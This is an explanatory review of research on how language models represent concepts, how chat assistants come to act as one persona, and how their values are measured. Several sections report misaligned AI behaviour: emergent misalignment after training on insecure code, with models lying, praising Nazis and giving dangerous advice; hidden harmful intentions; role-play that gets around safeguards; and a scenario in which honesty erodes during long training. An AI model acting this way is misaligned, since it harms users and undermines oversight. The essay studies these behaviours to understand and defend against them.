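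They then applied the probes to written reasoning about decisions and to descriptions of events from news articles, Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Quora and GPT-4o. In all six models, a probe gave higher readings on text about its own value than on text about the other nine. The readings on the event descriptions also agreed well with ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

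This is evidence that the abstract and concrete uses of a value share a direction. It would be stronger if Zhang and colleagues had excluded the value's name and its close synonyms from the event descriptions, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with their stories. The sentences about each value had to contain its name, so a probe could rely partly on vocabulary.

Steering the models by adding a value's direction made them more likely to judge that an event involved the value and to choose the action that fitted it. But it did not change their judgements of whether an abstract statement concerned the value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as "stable anchors" that resist steering.

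Zhang and colleagues also allow for a simpler explanation, which is that the models were already certain about the abstract statements, so steering could barely change their answers. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of answering "relevant", $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 0.50 then rises to 0.73, but a probability of 0.99 rises only to 0.996. They removed the clear-cut cases from the tests on events and decisions, while nearly all the abstract statements were clear-cut. The difference between the two kinds of test may therefore be due to the choice of items and not to how models store abstract ideas.

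### Concepts a model can put into words

Even if a direction for "curiosity" responds to the right stories, the network may not be able to reason with the concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could report in words, and found that these also carry much of the model's unspoken reasoning.

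#### The Jacobian lens

A small change to an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ also changes the final activation, at the same token and at later ones. For small changes the relation is roughly linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. The Jacobian for a single text reflects what that text happens to be about, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over token positions and a thousand texts:

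$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's normal final step gives every vocabulary entry a score. The highest-scoring entries are the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The method also gives each vocabulary entry its own direction at each layer.

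Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model was using it, the team measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained and exchanged the two amounts. If the amounts are $a$ and $b$, the new activation is

$$h' = h + (b-a)\,v_{\text{spider}} + (a-b)\,v_{\text{ant}}$$

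and everything else stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, the exchange produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the animals took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answers did, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction already contained some "8" and that the exchange just swapped the answers.

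#### One concept, many uses

If "France" is a concept and not just a step in one memorised sequence, replacing it should change the answers to many different questions to match. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the concept "France" with "China" in the same way in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered with China's. However, replacement succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 question types and several kinds of subject, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most failures came where the original concept was only weakly present, so the model may have been representing it another way.

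The concepts are not tied to one language. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its list in the middle layers included the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

#### What the model does without them

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the team replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently had the information about the language in more than one form, and continuing the passage did not depend on the form it could report.

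Suppressing the ten strongest of these directions at each token had similarly selective effects. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but under the most extensive suppression its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. So the sceptic's view that the model continues text fluently without deliberately using concepts fits some of its behaviour fairly well, but not how it answers questions that require an unstated intermediate step.

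About 25 of the directions are active at any one time in the middle layers, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this small part matters more than the rest. They used a separate method to compute directions for the intermediate concepts, then split each direction into a reportable part and a much larger remainder. Swapping the reportable part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the team also stopped the remainder from influencing the reportable part.

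The lens has limits that matter for the debate about meaning. It can show only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. It also gives an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can all appear without any sign of how they are connected. On the conceptual-role view, a concept's meaning comes from those connections. The exchanges give indirect evidence of them by showing which answers depend on which concepts.

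#### Two neuroscientists respond

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run without awareness, and a piece of information becomes conscious when a central system makes it available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the brain version of the theory, commented on the results in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* and called the findings a landmark. They discussed the work with the Anthropic team while it was in progress, and some of the experiments came from their suggestions, so they were not outside reviewers.

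One experiment tested deliberate avoidance. The model read a passage that implied France through croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one. When the team removed the "France" direction from the earlier of the layers studied, the model could still name France when asked to. But when asked for a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often as before. People also need to keep a word in mind to avoid saying it.

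Dehaene and Naccache also describe differences between the model and people. Human working memory holds about three or four items, while the model has 25 active directions. Many of those directions are facets of one idea, however, and later analyses put the number of separate ideas at about six. Activity in the brain can sustain itself in loops, while a language model processes each token in a single pass through its layers. The model has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its weights.

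They think that looking inside language models can now resolve the debate over whether the models are "parrots", and that it has revealed structured representations of concepts. They also suggest that the puzzle of subjective experience will fade once scientists understand how information is processed, which goes further than the evidence about concepts requires. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that claim. The results on two-step questions would hold even if global workspace theory turned out to be wrong.

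### Where models and people divide things differently

A network can have usable concepts that do not match people's. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Jurafsky, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv compared network and human concepts using psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people had sorted items into categories such as birds and furniture and rated how typical each item was.

Any set of categories has to balance two aims. Few, broad categories are economical, but they lump together things that differ. Shani and colleagues measured the balance with a score of the form

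$$L = \underbrace{\log_2 N - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\log_2 n_c}_{\text{complexity}} + \beta \underbrace{\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\,\sigma_c^2}_{\text{distortion}}$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $n_c$ the number in category $c$, $\sigma_c^2$ how widely those items are spread, and $\beta$ the importance of keeping the spread small. A lower score is better.

Suppose a robin, a sparrow, a penguin and an ostrich are at 1, 2, 8 and 9 on some scale. Putting them all in one category gives a complexity of 0 bits and a distortion of 12.5. Splitting them into two pairs raises the complexity to 1 bit and reduces the distortion to 0.25. The split is worth making unless $\beta$ is very small.

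The models' groupings matched people's broad categories much better than chance. They matched less well on finer distinctions within a category, such as people's judgment that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The models' groupings also scored better than the human categories on compression efficiency. Shani and colleagues concluded that language models tend toward efficient compression, while people keep distinctions that make compression less efficient but are useful for other purposes.

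Part of the models' advantage may come from how the comparison was made. An algorithm that groups items by their closeness in a model's own space will produce compact groups there, but people did not form their categories in that space. The comparison also relied largely on the lists in the models' lookup tables, before any layer has added context, so it measures the models' default associations more than the distinctions they can draw in a sentence.

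### Grades of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose three grades of understanding, each building on the one before. The evidence so far does not fit well with a yes-or-no answer about whether language models understand.

Conceptual understanding means connecting the many ways a thing can appear. One example is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different phrasings and languages, and for photographs of it. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge. The emotion vectors and the probes for values are evidence of the same quality.

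State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts in ways that match the facts, and updating those connections as things change. The two-step questions draw on stored facts of this kind, such as the number of legs a spider has. Beckmann and Queloz cite Othello-GPT as an example of updating. This small network was trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without being given the board or the rules, yet researchers could use probes to read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the position represented in the activations, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position.

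Othello-GPT learned to represent the board even though its training data contained only lists of moves, which shows that prediction can teach more than surface patterns. But Othello is much simpler than the world. A list of moves determines the position exactly, while a body of text leaves most of the world undescribed.

Principled understanding means replacing many separate facts with a rule that generates them. Some networks memorise their training examples first and much later, quite suddenly, become accurate on new ones, which researchers call grokking. The network often becomes simpler by standard measures as this happens, which fits with a general procedure replacing a store of examples. Large models also show traces of such procedures. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 ranked highest in successive layers, followed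 by the answer, 49.

Even so, Beckmann and Queloz regard machine understanding as radically unlike ours, because a network may run several different mechanisms for one task in parallel. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added two-digit numbers by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer was the method taught in schools, carrying the one. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the way people often give mistaken accounts of how they reached a decision.

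### Which objections survive

The language models in these experiments did more than reproduce superficial word patterns, at least on the tasks tested. A model that only reproduced such patterns would not respond to a dangerous dose mentioned in a cheerful message, or give the right number of legs for an ant when researchers replace its unstated concept of "spider" with "ant".

Bender and Koller's claim was narrower and is harder to dismiss. Text carries much evidence about intents, as Andreas's artificial encyclopedia showed for beliefs, so saying that a model learns nothing about them is too strong. But the relations between words do not always determine which things in the world the words refer to. If someone swapped "left" and "right" in everything ever written, a model trained on the altered text would have the same internal structure with the two labels reversed, because the words would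 keep the same kind of relations to one another. The model could not learn from the text which side of a real street is the left. If meaning requires that link to the world, a model trained only on text gets it from the people who wrote the text and those who read its answers. If conceptual role is enough, the model still lacks the link, but meaning does not depend on it. The experiments cannot settle which definition of meaning to use.

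The argument also applies only to systems trained purely to predict text, as Bender and Koller made clear. They compared such a system to one that learns the programming language Java from code without seeing what the programs do. Many current models also learn from images and from whether the code they write passes tests. This gives them some of the missing links between text and the world, though only for things that a picture or a test can show.

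The evidence mostly supports a different objection, that models do not understand as people do. Their categories are less sensitive to which examples people find typical, their emotion vectors reflect the current sentence more than any lasting state, and they can do a sum by one method and describe another. Predictions of a model's behaviour will sometimes be wrong if they assume that it uses a concept exactly as a person would.

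The objection that the models feel nothing also remains, because none of the experiments tested for feeling. Adding a "desperate" vector could make a model cheat more often whether or not the model felt anything.

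## How does a model settle on one speaker among many?

A base model can continue text by almost any kind of writer, but a chat assistant nearly always replies as the same helpful character. The leading explanation is that the network learned the traits that make up this character from human writing, and that post-training made it the usual speaker.

### Simulators and role-play

A writer known as janus set out an early version of this idea in the September 2022 essay "Simulators". janus compared a base model to the laws of physics, which determine how a thrown stone moves but have no preference about where it lands. Similarly, a base model can continue an angry letter without being angry. janus called the network a simulator and its characters simulacra, and warned against attributing a character's aims to the network.

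Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied a similar view to chat assistants in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023). One of their examples is the game of twenty questions, in which a person picks an object at the start and then answers questions about it. A chat model may respond that it has picked an object, but if the user regenerates the final reveal several times from the same point in the game, the model can name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. On this account, many players with different objects in mind remain possible during the game, and each answer rules some of them out.

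This is the same inference about a text's source that pretraining rewards, now applied to the model's own side of a conversation.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues gave the idea a name and stated it more exactly. The persona selection model makes four claims:

1. Pretraining teaches a network a distribution over personas. This includes many hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative.
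2. Post-training updates the distribution, with each training example as evidence. If the Assistant gives reply $y$ to input $x$ in training, hypotheses that predicted $y$ gain weight and hypotheses that predicted something else lose it.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. The Assistant's character largely determines how the product behaves. To predict the behaviour, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

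The theory allows that post-training can also teach new skills, such as the format a developer uses for calling software tools. It also allows that the Assistant may be inconsistent across contexts, and that the network can fall out of character or portray the character badly, as when a model that is good at mathematics states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character explains everything the system does.

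This view helps explain some odd results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Someone who uses those names is more likely to be writing in that century. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on text describing an AI assistant called Pangolin that responds in German. The text contained no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model replied in German when told that it was Pangolin.

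### Character traits before post-training

If post-training selects a character, the network should represent character traits before post-training begins. Researchers test this with persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To make one, they prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice or flattery, then prompt it to show the opposite, and a second model discards replies that don't show the requested behavior. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of replies, as with the value vectors described earlier.

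In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed persona vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex who wants to cause harm, and had the model generate a description of what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. The vector for "evil" reached full strength at about that point, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

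Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished chat model. Their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, so the directions changed a lot but remained recognisable. During post-training, training on good replies reduced rudeness, but malice and flattery fell only when the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets a persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, that the chat model's later layers still respond to the old directions. It doesn't show that those directions make up the Assistant's character. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion work as well in base models as in their chat versions, which again shows that the information is there early, but not how the network uses it.

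### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant among a model's other characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies that fitted it, then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

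The main direction was very similar in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. When the models answered as themselves, their activations lay only 3% of the full range from the consultants' end. Along the other directions, they lay nearer the middle.

Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the ordinary Assistant minus the average for the roles. Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt another identity. Qwen 3 32B, told to act as a debugger and asked its name, normally answered that it was Qwen. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

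To test whether the axis exists before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from chat models and added it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as they completed openings such as "My job is to". With the axis added, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. This suggests that the Assistant inherits much from helpful human professionals. It does not show that a base model contains a ready-made AI assistant, and Lu and colleagues think that associations such as being an AI come later.

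#### Drifting away from the Assistant

A chat model can leave this region without anyone trying to move it. Lu and colleagues ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when talking with distressed users or discussing their own nature. The user's latest message predicted the next reply's position well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (0.10). The model's character seems to depend more on the current message than on gradual drift over the conversation.

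Distance from the Assistant made harmful replies more likely, but the character the model adopted also mattered. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

The researchers also tried to keep the models in place. If $v$ is the Assistant direction, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the lowest reading they allow, the rule is

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

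With $\tau = 5$, a reading of 3 rises to 5, and a reading of 7 stays the same. Applying the limit cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on prompts that use a role to get around a model's safeguards. It did not lower scores on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit using the same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller.

### Insecure code and ill will

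The most discussed evidence for persona selection is an unintended effect of training called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests in which the assistant supplied insecure code without being asked to or warning the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

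On the persona selection model, the training changed what the network inferred about the Assistant's character. Suppose the network starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious, and that a malicious speaker is 500 times as likely as a well-meaning one to slip a security flaw into a user's program. After one such example, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{code}) = \frac{0.01 \times 500}{0.01 \times 500 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 0.83$$

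A malicious speaker would do harm in other ways, so bad medical advice also becomes more likely. If the user had instead asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class, a helpful speaker would supply it as readily as a malicious one. The ratio would then be 1 instead of 500, and the probability that the speaker is malicious would stay at 1%. Betley and colleagues ran a control with much the same code but an educational reason for requesting it, and did not find the broad ill will.

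The numbers 1% and 500 are invented, and critics of the persona selection model object that inventing numbers makes the theory too easy to fit to any result. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the critics argue that if training on the code had left the language model's character unchanged, a supporter could have explained that result just as well.

Suppose 10% of speakers are careless and write such code 250 times as often as a competent, well-meaning one. With malicious speakers still at 1%, the probability of malice after one example becomes

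$$\frac{0.01 \times 500}{0.01 \times 500 + 0.10 \times 250 + 0.89 \times 1} \approx 0.16$$

This is far below 83%, but still a rise from 1%. So the theory predicts the direction of the change fairly firmly, provided the code looks more typical of malice than of carelessness, but it hardly predicts the size. Many of the training examples do look deliberate, with flaws the task didn't call for. Still, the critics are right that explaining a known result is weaker support than predicting a new one.

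#### The "toxic persona" feature

Researchers can also check whether the network's activations change as this account implies. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They then compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad code or bad advice. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that affected misbehaviour most strongly.

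The strongest of the ten features responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed their misbehaviour. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm, including one for long passages of satirical bad advice. Such characters and sarcasm are plausible sources of bad advice in human writing, so the misbehaviour is hard to explain as a general loss of quality.

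The feature also gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the team's tests still found no misaligned answers at that point.

Training by reward had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. The reward was a single number, so the model had no examples of a villain's writing to copy. It still became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

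These experiments used one company's models, but Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories of villains and domination.

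### Inoculation prompting

If a bad example harms a model through what it implies about the speaker, giving the example a different explanation should prevent the harm. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea. Developers include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour in the training examples, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested the method on harmless traits by training GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. The prompt already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to make it a general habit.

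They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its responses elsewhere were much less malicious. A prompt that described subtle errors in the code also reduced the malice, while a similar one that mentioned writing code but no errors did not, so the effect probably depended on the meaning of the added text.

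Tan and colleagues also trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. It too became somewhat misaligned, which is harder to explain, and the "malicious, evil" prompt reduced this misalignment as well. They suggest that the network somehow treats such answers as evidence of malign intent. But odd taste in music is weak evidence of malice, and the training may simply have moved the model away from its usual character, making other characters, including harmful ones, more likely.

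#### Ill will that depends on context

Inoculation often limits misalignment to certain prompts instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the new prompt meant the opposite. A GPT-4.1 model trained on the supposedly harmless educational examples also gave misaligned answers when told that a task was for educational purposes.

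Mixing in good examples had the same weakness. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. In another test, 90% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful replies. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under normal conditions, and 25% of the time when it had to format its answer as Python code.

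The persona selection model is consistent with this, since it allows the Assistant to vary with context. A character who is malicious only around fish also fits the recipes better than one who is always malicious. But few people in human writing are like that, so training seems to have built a new character more than it selected an existing one.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly brought the behaviour back produced activations close to those of the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activations predicted a prompt's strength better than similarity in wording did. This would explain why a prompt with the opposite meaning can still bring the behaviour back, if the network represents the two prompts in a similar way.

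### Where the Bayesian picture breaks down

If training followed Bayes' rule literally, a second insecure program would raise the probability of malice in the invented example from 83% to 99.96%. Training actually changes the weights gradually over thousands of examples, and the resulting models misbehave only some of the time.

Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent pieces of evidence doesn't affect the conclusion, but order does matter in training. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples removed nearly all the misaligned answers. If this were Bayesian updating about one fixed character, each secure program would have to be as strong evidence against malice as fifty insecure programs are for it.

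The rule is better thought of as a guide to which traits will rise or fall together. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict view, that all further training only conditions a predictive model, is somewhat too strong. One reason is that chat models have some features their base models lack. These made up under 1% of the features in one study, and many concern specific habits such as refusing requests.

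### A test with hidden intentions

The persona selection model makes a testable prediction that a base model should already be able to predict how different kinds of assistant would write. Amram (2026) tested this with Olmo 3 7B in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*. Amram gave a chat model a hidden instruction to have a secret desire to harm the user while acting helpful, harmless and honest. The chat model then answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do about being given too much change, and Amram filtered out any answers that looked harmful or unusual.

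The base model read each remaining answer $x$ twice, once after a description $A$ of a secretly harmful assistant and once after a neutral description $B$. The score was the difference in log-probability:

$$\Lambda(x) = \log P(x \mid A) - \log P(x \mid B)$$

This score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the code example, but here it comes from a real network. A single answer is often weak evidence. In a comparison between a secretly harmful assistant and a secretly friendly one, for example, the harmful assistant's advice about a classmate who did too little group work scored 0.7, meaning that the advice was about twice as likely under the harmful description as under the friendly one. Amram therefore added up the scores of 30 answers.

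The totals distinguished the secretly harmful model from one with no hidden instruction, with an AUC of 0.94 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When Amram asked chat models directly which assistant had written the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the model that had written them scored 0.36. Qwen's base model, from a different family, did nearly as well as Olmo's own.

This is good evidence that pretraining links descriptions of a character to faint writing habits. It does not directly test selection by post-training, because the hidden intention came from an instruction. The method also could not distinguish the harmful intention from the friendly one when the model wrote only sequences of numbers (0.52).

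### Does anything besides the persona have aims?

Even if the Assistant's character explains most of what a chat model does, the network might have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether it does.

At one extreme, some people compare the network to a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Online drawings give it a smiling mask, which represents the Assistant. On this view, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. It could stop playing the Assistant in some unfamiliar situation, so studying the Assistant would not be enough to make the system safe.

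At the other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program. In this view, all the aims belong to the characters, which is how janus thought of base models. Post-training may add simple changes, such as a filter on sexual content, but it doesn't add a new source of goals.

In the router view, which lies in between, post-training creates a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For example, a network might be able to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system misleads its users although neither character lies, so a search for signs of lying might find nothing.

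There may also be a second human-like figure behind the Assistant. This could be an actor with its own aims who is playing the Assistant. Or the network may be like an author telling a story in which a helpful assistant later turns bad, in which case nothing in the Assistant's present character would reveal the ending.

#### The coin flip

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message to continue. In it, the user says they will flip a coin, then ask for the probability of rolling a seven with two dice if it lands heads, or for a program to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just as the coin lands.

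The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the experiment, which used different tasks and swapped heads and tails, it also favoured the outcome that led to the Assistant's preferred task. The base model gave each outcome a probability of around 50%, as expected for a fair coin.

This result complicates the operating system view because the words are the user's, and the Assistant can't control how a coin lands. If the network were only predicting the text, the probability it gave each side should have stayed near 50%. Something in post-training made the Assistant's preferences affect text outside its own turns.

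But each view can explain the result. The network may have acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's. It may have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would want. Or the Assistant's traits may have spread to every character the network plays, including the user. The experiment is evidence against the network being a pure predictor, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

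Other behaviour is evidence against a shoggoth with strong goals. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. An agent with its own plans would have little reason to do that, although a single example cannot rule out an agent that acts only in rare situations.

### Selecting a character or distorting one

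Most of these experiments involve fairly brief training. Some critics expect long reinforcement learning to change the Assistant into something that no longer resembles any character in human writing. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how this might happen. In the scenario, early post-training gives the model the identity of a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot. Long training on difficult tasks then rewards success more than honesty, and the meaning of "honest" gradually stretches until a convenient falsehood no longer counts as a lie. Useful intermediate goals, such as acquiring information, become goals in their own right.

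On this account there is still one character, with no monster behind it, but the character has changed so much that knowing how honest people behave no longer helps predict its behavior. The persona selection model would then fail in practice even if it correctly described the Assistant's origins.

*Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that human raters in post-training judge single replies for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, rather than choosing between whole characters. Several characters could give the same well-rated replies but behave differently in situations that no rater saw, so the training would not determine which of them the model learned.

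Marks and colleagues accept that selection may become a poorer description as post-training grows. They compare post-training to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into a bat's wing and a whale's flipper. They point out that networks with no pretraining have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without a human model. Their impression is that the theory did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training expanded greatly. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* expresses confidence that personas are an important part of how assistants behave, but less confidence that they fully explain that behaviour or will remain a good explanation.

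So far, the experiments on reinforcement learning support selection. Rewarding wrong answers brought out a recognisable villain in o3-mini, and in Olmo 3 the final stage of reinforcement learning barely changed the effects of the persona vectors. But both training runs were short compared with pretraining, and the distortion that *AI 2027* describes would build up slowly. A better test would check at intervals during one very long run whether the directions from pretraining still steer the model, and whether words such as "honest" still go with the same behaviour.

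## Which values appear when models are tested?

Researchers can test a chat model's values by giving it a questionnaire, making it choose between two options, or reading what it writes to real users. These methods often produce different results for the same model. Each gives the network different text, so each may bring out a somewhat different version of the Assistant.

### Questionnaires written for people

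A questionnaire measures how strongly respondents agree with statements or how important they consider various things. Thousands of people have already answered the same questions, so researchers can compare a model's answers with theirs. But the same answer may not mean the same thing when a model gives it. A person who tells a pollster that religion is very important probably prays, but we can't infer any comparable behavior from a model's answer.

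*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested 106 models, 23 closed and 83 open, on 242 questions from the World Values Survey. Each question came with a description of the respondent's situation, which varied economic conditions, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchy. Each of these had five levels of pressure, which makes $5^4 = 625$ situations. That is 151,250 questions per model, or about 16 million in total. The paper reports about 31.8 million queries, nearly twice as many, perhaps because the team tested models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

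The team turned the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values, for which other researchers have computed directions inside models. Five language models voted on which values each question concerned. All five linked a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, so answering "very important" raises both scores. But benevolence, or concern for people close to oneself, seems at least as natural a match.

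Descriptions of social norms significantly shifted eight of the ten values in the models' answers, and descriptions of hierarchy shifted six. Power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, money, norms and hierarchy affected their answers 10% to 14% less, but risk affected them 13% more.

Zhang and colleagues also report that models "swing" between answers when asked the same question repeatedly. They tested this on a different task, predicting the emoji that belongs with a tweet. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the items across five runs, even at a low temperature. Choosing an emoji is not a value judgement, so this result is only weak evidence about how consistent the survey answers are.

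For comparison, the team scored about 95,000 people who had taken the survey. Most models fell at or beyond the edge of the human range. On average, a selection of closed models lay 0.98 from the average human profile and a selection of open ones 0.75, compared with a typical distance between people of 0.53. Exceptions included Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.61, and the small open model Hunyuan 7B, at 0.41.

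About 92% of the squared gap between models and national groups came from differences in their averages, and the scoring may have exaggerated those differences. Psychologists subtract each respondent's average rating, but the team's formulas do not, so a model that readily agrees with positive statements would look unusual on many values at once.

About half of the selected models also varied less than the least varied national group. But a country's variation comes from different people, and each model is a single system tested in 625 situations. One person who answered in 625 situations would probably also vary less than a country.

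The study is good evidence that models tend to answer this survey in particular ways, and that these differ from how most people answer it. It is weaker evidence for the "intrinsic value system" that Zhang and colleagues infer, because a different test can give a very different ranking.

### Choices between two outcomes

A forced choice measures which of two things a model puts first, so the model cannot rate everything as important. But because "A" and "B" are the only answers allowed, the method can appear to show a preference where the model has none.

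In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used models' choices between outcomes to argue that large models have coherent values. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

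They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how much the model prefers each outcome, that would explain the choices. Since a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question, each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

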